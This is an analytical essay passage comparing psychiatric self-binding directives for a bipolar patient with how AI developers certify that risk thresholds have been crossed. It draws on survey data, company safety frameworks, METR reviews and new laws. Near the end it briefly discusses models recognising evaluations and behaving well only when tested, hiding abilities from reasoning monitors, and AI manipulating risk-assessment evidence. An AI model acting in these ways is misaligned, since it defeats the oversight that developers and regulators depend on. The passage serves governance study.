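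Their participants also had a later trigger in mind than P does. Of the 106, 62 took the option to define when the directive should take effect, and most of those chose the point at which they used crisis services or entered hospital, which is usually after the first week.

Nobody asked them whether they wanted to be able to withdraw while they still had capacity. In the UK survey by Gergel and colleagues, few respondents believed that they kept their capacity when unwell, but most of those few did not endorse self-binding directives, which hints at an answer. P might well be an exception, but he would have to say so explicitly in the document, and his psychiatrist would have to ask him what he meant by "some control".

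## Whether people later approve of having been overruled

If P's doctors overrule him in October and he thanks them in December, his thanks may seem to show that they were right. The psychiatrist Alan Stone based a theory of compulsory treatment on this idea in his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law*. According to Peele's (1976) review of the book, the test in Stone's "thank you theory" is whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for confining and treating him against his will.

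Stone's test, as quoted by another reviewer, Jonas Robitscher, is whether a "reasonable man" with this illness would give up some freedom, in this particular institution, for treatment that produces a known range of results in similar cases. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Doctors can apply the test before they act, because it concerns what a reasonable patient would accept, not how many patients are later grateful. Later researchers put the question to real patients after the event, which produces evidence but comes too late to help doctors decide whether to overrule those patients.

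The theory can also run together three things that P might say:

- In summer, while well, he says that he wants a directive.
- In December, he says that he needed the treatment he got in October.
- In December, he says that the staff were right to overrule him on that day, in that way, under that directive.

A patient could want a directive and agree afterwards that he had been ill, yet still object to when or how the staff overrode him. He might think that they came a week too early, or that they should have waited for his brother before holding him down.

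### What people want beforehand

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who gave usable answers, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. *Why have I not been told about this?* gives a lower figure of 641 (69%), counting only those who also wanted to write their plan with a psychiatrist or GP. The paper warns that even this lower figure is not a direct endorsement of self-binding directives.

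That caution is justified, because the question asked whether staff should respect a care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it when unwell, and did not mention detention or force. Someone who wanted to rule out a particular drug could also have said yes. In the same survey, 20% thought that a plan should contain a refusal of all medication, and they were about as likely as the rest to favour self-binding with a doctor's involvement.

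Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave. Of these 565, 82% endorsed self-binding, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected it. Endorsement was higher in this group than among all respondents (77%), partly because only 31% of ambivalent people gave a usable reason, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents. The 77% is therefore the better guide to respondents' overall views.

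Most supporters cited distorted thinking, 58 mentioned practical benefits such as ensuring treatment, and 36 mentioned benefits such as autonomy or empowerment. One person who already gave staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Among the 65 opponents, 33 had practical concerns about writing or using a directive, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and 26 thought that overruling them would violate their rights or show disrespect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic and did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment in either state. A directive limited to depression might suit this person, if a psychiatrist would agree to write one.

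People in all three groups had practical worries, including 36 of the 37 ambivalent respondents. A common worry was that the directive would go out of date. Only twelve people, six of them supporters, were concerned about making sure that capacity was definitely impaired when staff carried out the directive. Respondents mostly described becoming unwell as a clear shift in their thinking, but that may be how it looks in hindsight, and an assessor might not be able to recognise the shift in the first week.

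Experience of compulsion did not seem to turn people against self-binding. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents. Trust in healthcare professionals mattered more. People who lacked it had less than half the odds of wanting self-binding with a doctor's involvement, and this was the only association that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Someone willing to sign a directive with a psychiatrist they know might not want a stranger to carry it out.

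The survey cannot show how common support is among people with bipolar disorder generally. Including carers, only 5.6% of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and people already interested in planning ahead were presumably more likely to do so. Two-thirds of the respondents with the disorder had never been detained.

Gergel and colleagues searched for earlier studies of self-binding and found only three very small interview surveys, all of which included both clinicians and service users. In 2004, Varekamp studied the opinions of psychiatrists and clients in the Netherlands. For *Ulysses Arrangements*, Gremmen, Beekman and colleagues interviewed people directly involved while the Dutch cabinet was still considering a change in the law. They thought that the debate paid too much attention to the individual's autonomy and too little to relationships, responsibility and mutuality. On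 their approach, it would matter how P's psychiatrist and brother treated him while carrying out the directive, as well as whether they followed it. But neither Varekamp nor Gremmen's team could ask people how they felt about an override under the Dutch law, because it did not yet exist.

### What patients say after compulsory treatment

Researchers who interviewed patients after a hospital admission did not all ask the same question. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999) asked American patients whether they had needed to be in hospital. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010) asked involuntary patients in eleven European countries whether they now thought their admission was right or wrong. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London asked patients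 who had lacked capacity whether doctors had made the right decisions for them, and researchers in a larger English study asked detained patients whether their admission was justified.

| Patients who answered | When | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in two American hospitals who had said at admission that they did not need to be there | Some weeks after discharge | 52% |
| 35 at the Maudsley who had lost and regained capacity | At discharge or after a month | 83% |
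| 1,732 involuntary patients in eleven countries | After one month | 55% |
| 1,497 involuntary patients in eleven countries | After three months | 63% |
| 396 detained patients from 22 English hospitals | After a year | 40% |

The American figure overstates how often committed patients change their minds, because 41% of the patients who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily. Among those who were committed, only 39% changed their minds. This committed group is the closest match in the study to someone like P, whom staff would admit despite his refusal.

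Gardner and colleagues also tested whether patients had changed their answers because they were in a better mood. If so, their other answers about the admission should have become more favourable too, but patients reported as much coercion after discharge as at admission and rated the process no fairer. Many had come to believe that they had needed hospital, but the researchers saw little sign that those who had been coerced were grateful, so "thank you" is a misleading name for what these patients said.

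The Maudsley study is the most relevant to a directive based on capacity because it separates patients who regained capacity from those who did not. The researchers followed up 94 patients who had lacked capacity at admission, of whom 35 had regained it. Of those 35, 21 had been detained, and 17 of the 21 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them. Among the patients who still lacked capacity, only 20 of the 49 who answered approved.

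People may be more likely to approve once they can think clearly, but part of the gap may come from the capacity test itself. A man who still insists that he was never ill is likely to disapprove of his treatment and also to fail the test on appreciation, so his disapproval would not lower the 83% figure. Across both groups, 49 of 84 patients (58%) approved, which is close to the European figure after one month.

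The European results vary widely between countries. After three months, 86% of patients at the Italian site thought their admission was right, compared with 46% at the Swedish site and 54% in east London. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and living situation did not explain the variation. Although each country was represented by only one to five hospitals, Priebe and colleagues suggest that law and practice may matter. If so, approval partly depends on how a particular service treats people, and a figure from one country is weak evidence of what P would think in another.

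Patients with affective disorders, including bipolar disorder, were somewhat more positive about their admission than patients with schizophrenia. Priebe and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted only scores above 5 as approval. After three months, 37% of patients scored 5 or lower, but this included about 11% who chose exactly 5, so roughly a quarter thought that their admission was more wrong than right.

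The kind of force also seems to matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016) reports interviews at three months with 1,353 involuntary patients in ten European countries, probably many of the same people. Of those whom staff had medicated by force, 58% approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others. Seclusion and restraint had no clear association with approval. The difference for medication is modest, and staff may have forced medication on people who already objected more strongly to being there. The difference still supports letting P rule out forced injections in his directive.

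Yes-or-no answers can mislead because some patients have mixed views. In interviews by Katsakou and colleagues, some involuntary patients believed that they had needed acute treatment and that hospital had averted further harm, but thought that help in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. If asked only whether they had needed treatment, these patients could count as supporters of an override that they thought was avoidable.

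### What people think of an override under their own directive

None of these patients is known to have asked for compulsion in advance. There is hardly any evidence on how often people approve when staff overrule them under a directive they wrote themselves. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed only seven Dutch service users with experience of directives.

The closest figures come from the Bipolar UK survey, in which 88 people said their advance plan had been used in a crisis. Of these, 55% were happy with how it had been used, and 60% said it had improved their experience of treatment. But these were ordinary plans, and many were informal. Some people could also have been unhappy because staff ignored the plan, as only half said staff had respected it highly or completely.

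People may be more likely to approve of being overruled under a directive than under ordinary detention, because they chose the directive and know the treatment. But they may also feel more betrayed if staff act too early or use more force than they agreed to. Approval rates for ordinary detention cannot show which effect is larger.

A study in the Netherlands could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would enrol people when they sign a directive and follow all of them, including those whose directive is never activated. Each time somebody reported the warning signs, the researchers would record which signs were present, whether the person had capacity, who made the finding and what the staff did. An interviewer from outside the service would then see the person once they had regained capacity, and again a year later, and ask separate questions:

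1. Had the state described in the directive arrived?
2. Was it right to overrule you at that point?
3. Was the amount of force acceptable?
4. Would you sign the same directive again?

The study would also need to interview people who showed the signs but whose directives nobody carried out. If most of them were angry about being left alone, that would support P's complaint. If most were relieved, that would be evidence against binding them so early.

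Such a study would take years because directives are rare. Even with 100 activations and 70% approval, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. The yearly renewals under the 2006 Act could have provided some evidence with less effort. Researchers could have used the register to compare renewal rates between people whose directives had been activated and people whose directives had not. Some people who approved would have let their directive lapse because of the paperwork, but a much lower renewal rate after activation would have been a warning that others disapproved.

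### Whether later approval justifies the override

Even a high approval rate from a good study would be hard to interpret, for several reasons. One is that patients may approve because they depend on the people they are judging. Half the European patients were still in hospital after a month, and patients who want to go home have a reason to sound cooperative. The Maudsley researchers told patients that their answers would not affect their treatment, but could not be sure that everyone believed this.

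Patients' wish to please the staff is probably not the main explanation for the European results. Approval rose between the first and third months, and by the third month most patients had gone home and had less reason to please the staff. However, the two groups of respondents were not exactly the same, so dropout could explain part of the rise.

A deeper worry is that the treatment itself may produce the approval. If a drug made everyone who took it grateful for having taken it, their gratitude would not be evidence that giving it was right. Real psychiatric drugs do not have this effect, and many patients resent them, but a person's opinion after weeks of medication and talks with staff is not independent of what the staff did. P's approval would count for more if he still approved a year later, after a long time away from the hospital, and if his reasons matched what he cared about before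 the admission. How much it counts depends partly on which of his views are authentic, which is hard to establish.

Missing patients are a more measurable problem. The English researchers interviewed 778 people soon after admission but only 396 of them a year later. The approval rate among all 778 would be about 20% if everyone they lost disapproved and about 69% if everyone they lost approved. Neither extreme is likely, but people who feel wronged by a hospital have a reason to avoid its researchers. Gardner and colleagues lost contact with 38% of their patients. Those patients had answered much like the others at admission, but their later views are unknown.

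Approval also comes too late to help the certifier. A psychiatrist who sees P in his first week cannot know whether he will approve in December. She could use an approval rate as a forecast, but if 63% of patients approve of their admission, she still does not know whether P will be one of them. Her patients also differ from those in the studies, most of whom were ill enough for ordinary detention.

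Early intervention makes this worse, because P may not be able to tell afterwards whether it was necessary. Suppose he books a trip and starts talking fast, then spends three weeks in hospital, and no episode develops. Treatment may have stopped one, or he may just have been in a good mood, and the two would look much the same to him in December. He might sincerely thank the staff for preventing an episode that was never coming. His approval can show that he is content with how the staff treated him, but not that the foreseen state had arrived.

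Gardner and colleagues quote a more modest view from Alan Wertheimer, who wrote about the philosophy of coercion. He argued that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this may show that it was right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". Their approval does not cancel the refusal or the coercion. On this view, approval rates can support a general policy of sometimes overruling people who lack capacity, but they are much weaker support for overruling P in the first week if he can still decide.

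### Revising the directive before the next episode

A defender of directives can accept most of this and reply that P's approval in December matters mainly for the next episode. Although P cannot authorise October's admission in retrospect, he can decide whether staff should do the same again, and about twenty admissions have given him many chances to form a view. If he looks back at the last episode and leaves the directive unchanged, the next certifier has his considered judgment before she acts.

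A review after each episode also lets P judge separately the three things that the thank-you theory treats as one. He could approve of the treatment but ask for less force, or approve of the force but ask the staff to wait for a third warning sign. He could also conclude that the override was a mistake and cancel the directive.

This kind of review needs a record made at the time, because P may remember little of the episode or remember it differently from his family. The record should include the date of each sign, the findings on capacity, the reasons he gave for refusing, and what the staff did. It should also cover episodes in which nobody acted, since otherwise P would learn about the harms of being overruled but not those of being left alone. The post-crisis meeting that the international experts recommended in 2023 would be a natural time for the review, but P should also have a chance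 to reconsider once he has been home for some time and can speak to somebody outside the treating team.

A personal record is short, however. *Why have I not been told about this?* cites research in which people with the more severe form of the disorder had an episode about every two and a half years, so three activations might take more than seven years. P's approval of all three would be encouraging but not conclusive, because someone who approved of only 37% of such overrides would still approve of three in a row about one time in twenty. The certifier may learn more from P's reasons than from the count, especially if P can say which signs came first and what he would have lost without treatment.

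The reply is weakest for people who have had only one episode. They might start with a cautious directive that takes effect only at a late stage, then revise it to take effect earlier if they find that staff stepped in too late. Reviews also cannot fully solve the problem that staff may have intervened when no episode was coming. P could ask staff to watch him at home for a few more days next time, but he would be taking the risk that the episode was real.

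A revised directive also has to reach the people who will use it. Of the UK survey respondents who had made an advance plan, only 36% said it was in their psychiatric notes, and 11% did not know where it was. P could revise his list of signs in December, and staff could still act on the old version in the spring.

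## Who decides that an AI risk threshold has been crossed

Like P, AI developers write down in advance what should happen when a foreseen danger arrives, but unlike him they also decide whether it has arrived. Their published policies, called safety frameworks, state which levels of risk call for which safeguards, or for a halt. Most of the rules in these frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model that require a stated response. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's threshold for "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Tests can inform that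 finding, but someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many".

### The procedure at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version, 3.4, on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a second version, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The three companies divide the work like this:

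| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with some outside testing | Its own staff, and outsiders when it thinks a release warrants them | Its own staff, with some outside testing |
| Who makes the finding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Safety staff raise an alert; internal councils review the response |
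| Who may overrule it | No stated procedure | The board | No stated procedure outside the councils |
| What outsiders see | Redacted Risk Reports and a report on each major model | Results published with major releases | Results published with major releases |
| Who can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the two officers | The leadership, on the group's advice | The company |

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board and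 the Trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much the same danger.

Both certifiers therefore work inside the company. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches, although staff can report them to another executive instead. The board keeps its ordinary powers over the chief executive, but the policy doesn't require it to confirm a finding that a model is below a threshold. The Trust may also be weaker than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

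Anthropic must get a full external review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to cross the threshold for automated research, and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. If Anthropic wrongly finds that a model is below the threshold, no review is required, even though that is the mistake a reviewer would most need to catch. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for a review whatever the finding, and Anthropic has also arranged some reviews voluntarily.

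METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out several of these on differing terms. METR (2026) drafted a September summary on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could then edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact that review, but redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a third assessment, published in November. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still tell readers where its conclusions depended on redacted material.

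OpenAI's procedure separates the recommendation from the decision. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and judges whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can accept or reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse that decision. If the chief executive rejected a finding, the group's recommendation would still be on record, though the public might never see it.

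Google DeepMind sets an alert level for its tests below what it calls a critical capability level. The alert should go off before a model becomes dangerous, leaving time to prepare a response, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review. How much time it leaves depends on how fast models improve between tests.

At Anthropic, a finding also has fewer automatic consequences than it used to. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a similar commitment. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that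 if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for instance if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Otherwise, a finding leads to more security research, logging, testing and reporting, but does not necessarily stop development.

OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Both companies can therefore find that a model has crossed a threshold and base their response on what their rivals are doing.

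### What the law adds

GovAI notes that lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York built on these company frameworks. Their laws mostly regulate what a developer must write down, follow and disclose, and leave the developer to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under its chapter on safety and security, the developer defines its own risk tiers, assesses the model against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer may not put the model on the market. The developer must send its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It must normally also have independent outside evaluators assess the model, unless the model is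 similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Act goes further than the code. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public body can therefore replace the developer's judgment with its own, but it would probably do so only after the model was on sale.

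California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves large developers, not officials, to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, which matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. If the developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

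New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to the California law. The act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Developers may keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address Californian and European rules, and it says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and its main policy does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk. A company might therefore depart from its voluntary policy without breaking the framework the state can enforce.

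### Acting before the threshold is established

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that requires them. The safeguards include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic explained in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it had clearly ruled out passing the threshold for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

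The policy encouraged this result because, since October 2024, it had required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold and, when in doubt, to apply the safeguards. The rule is sensible when failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold could help someone build a weapon, and a false alarm mainly means the filters refuse some harmless questions.

Anthropic still controlled what the safeguards had to achieve. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. The company said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to it. That may be right, but no outsider had to agree before the weaker standard applied.

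Activation also did not guarantee that the safeguards kept working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In August 2026 OpenAI also acted on a danger it could not rule out. Tests over a few days showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity by Astra, a model it had not yet released. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and announced this the next day. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that used the model but did not yet meet the stricter rules.

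The Preparedness Framework has a more drastic rule for the Critical level: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI did not announce a general halt or say whether its new controls met that standard. Since it had not found that Astra was Critical, it could argue that the rule did not yet apply. A developer can readily add filters on suspicion alone because it can keep selling the model, but it has much more reason to wait for proof before it stops developing one.

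The Preparedness Framework's thresholds cover what a model can do in three areas, none of which is honesty. If the company released a model that often deceived its users, outsiders could not show from those thresholds alone that the company had broken a rule.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

The best-documented disagreement about a developer's own threshold concerns automated research at Anthropic. The threshold marks the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the development of AI, which could bring all the other dangers closer very quickly. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if three other conditions hold:

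1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. The automation of research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

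Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If capabilities normally grew ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to grow 81-fold in the same time.

Even before the dispute, Anthropic had trouble applying its research threshold. In February 2026, it found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's risk report from that month adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

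Anthropic also reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The next Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed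 that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If growth is normally ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the acceleration since October 2025 as roughly 1.3 to 3, which in the same example means about 17-fold to 729-fold growth. With a range that wide, the decision depends mainly on how much evidence the certifier requires, and the policy does not set a level of confidence.

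Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public assessment that it already had, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed as of July.

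Cotra also argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling it through methods alone would require them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter about equally, researchers must work about four to nine times as fast. Keeping up the new pace gets harder as the easier ideas run out, so Cotra roughly estimates that they must work about ten times as fast. The model is very simple and its inputs are uncertain, but the direction of the argument seems right. The company's research may therefore have changed far more than the threshold suggests by the time the overall pace has doubled.

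Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it warned in a 2 November amendment to its share prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it reported, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in another amendment that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole course of research.

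Relying on expectations makes sense because measurements of progress arrive late. According to the prospectus, Anthropic had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic had asked METR to leave out forecasts for future models. The company said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

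Mowshowitz predicts in another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic's July revision partly supports this, because it narrowed the threshold a week before the date the August report covered. But Anthropic published its reasons and four months later found that it had met the narrower version. The prospectus may have helped, since a company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide known risks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

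### Why the finding is getting harder to make

A hard test can show that a model is below a threshold if the model fails it, but once the model passes, the test no longer shows how much further its abilities go. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread some complicated instructions and sometimes chose poor measures of success. METR based this judgment on several kinds of evidence, and no single score could have replaced it.

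When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 three months later, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. As standard tests become less informative, more of the useful evidence comes from trends, internal data and staff opinions, most of which only the developer has.

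In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported how quickly METR's tasks were becoming too easy. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. It doubles about every 3.6 months.

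Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate, because skilled people have to do them first. If METR wanted fifty new 27-hour tasks and timed two people on each, the work would take 2,700 hours, or nearly seven weeks for ten people working full time. At the current rate, the models' horizon would grow by about a third in that time, to 36 hours. More money would help, but examiners can't simply mark answers right or wrong when testing some of the most important abilities, such as choosing a good research question.

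Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model suspected a test in 95% of 1,000 cases, testers would have only 50 cases in which it showed no suspicion, too few to reveal a rare kind of misconduct.

Testers can look for signs that a model suspects a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR could see this reasoning when it tested Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's monitors read Astra's. But a model that hid an ability, or behaved well only because it suspected a test, might leave little evidence if its written reasoning did not mention this.

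AI systems may also do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, so Anthropic's policy recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence once they reach the research threshold. The August report already includes Claude's review of one of the report's risk assessments. Such a review may catch mistakes that people miss, but the board, the Trust and outside reviewers cannot treat it as an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

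## How far the psychiatric case carries over to AI thresholds

People at AI companies have also used the image of Ulysses at the mast. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of the new version, explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. He says it was easy to see the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company could always revise it.

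Karnofsky thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to write good rigid rules, so a company can end up bound to measures that do little for safety. The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed thieves, which might have meant pausing for years while competitors continued. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk. He thinks most people would see a company that stopped work in the grey zone as raising a false alarm.

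Readers on the forum LessWrong objected in comments on the post. One wrote that Anthropic staff had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. Another argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had generally discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing on such commitments.

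The objection is right about what the promise could do. A policy that a company can rewrite does not bind it, just as a directive does not bind people in Michigan and Kentucky who can cancel it at any time. It is harder to say whether Anthropic cancelled its commitment for good reasons. P could fairly cancel his directive in summer, but hardly in the first week of an episode. Karnofsky wanted to make the change well before the last possible moment, which seems similar to cancelling in summer. But he also says that the old policy was already putting pressure on the company's risk assessments, which seems closer to cancelling in the first week of an episode.

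*Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short forum post, applies the Ulysses story to humanity and calls for people to choose their limits while they still can. It doesn't say who would decide that the limits apply, but it suggests that Ulysses, once untied, might hire a new crew of ignorant sailors and go back to the Sirens. A company could similarly get around its limits by replacing the people who objected.

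None of these writers draws on experience with psychiatric directives, so the comparison with P is an inference from that experience, not their view.

### A dangerous model and a developer under pressure

The trigger for restraining an AI developer could be that a model has become dangerous, or that commercial or competitive pressure has impaired the developer's judgement. Either can be true without the other. For example, a careful company may still build a dangerous model.

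P's fast speech and travel plans matter to his directive because they suggest that he will soon be unable to weigh a decision about treatment. But a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold implies nothing about the state of mind of the people who built the model.

The two facts are connected because the developer usually certifies whether the model is dangerous, and pressure may have impaired the developer's judgement on that question. It is as if P's directive took effect only when P himself reported that the strangers in his flat were a threat.

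There is some evidence that AI companies face pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, a risk assessment finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable findings.

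Competitive pressure can influence a company's decision without impairing its judgement. A company may admit that its model is dangerous and carry on because it believes a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The decision may be wrong, but it resembles a competent refusal, because the company has understood and weighed the risk. The case for calling its judgement impaired is much stronger if the pressure changes what it believes about the model.

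Karnofsky proposes attaching fewer consequences to a finding that a threshold has been met, so that the company can be honest about the risk. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold fits his view, since the finding no longer forced a pause. But a finding with few consequences restrains the company less. An alternative, drawn from psychiatric directives, is to keep the consequences and have someone other than the company make the finding.

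### Signs of impaired judgement in a company

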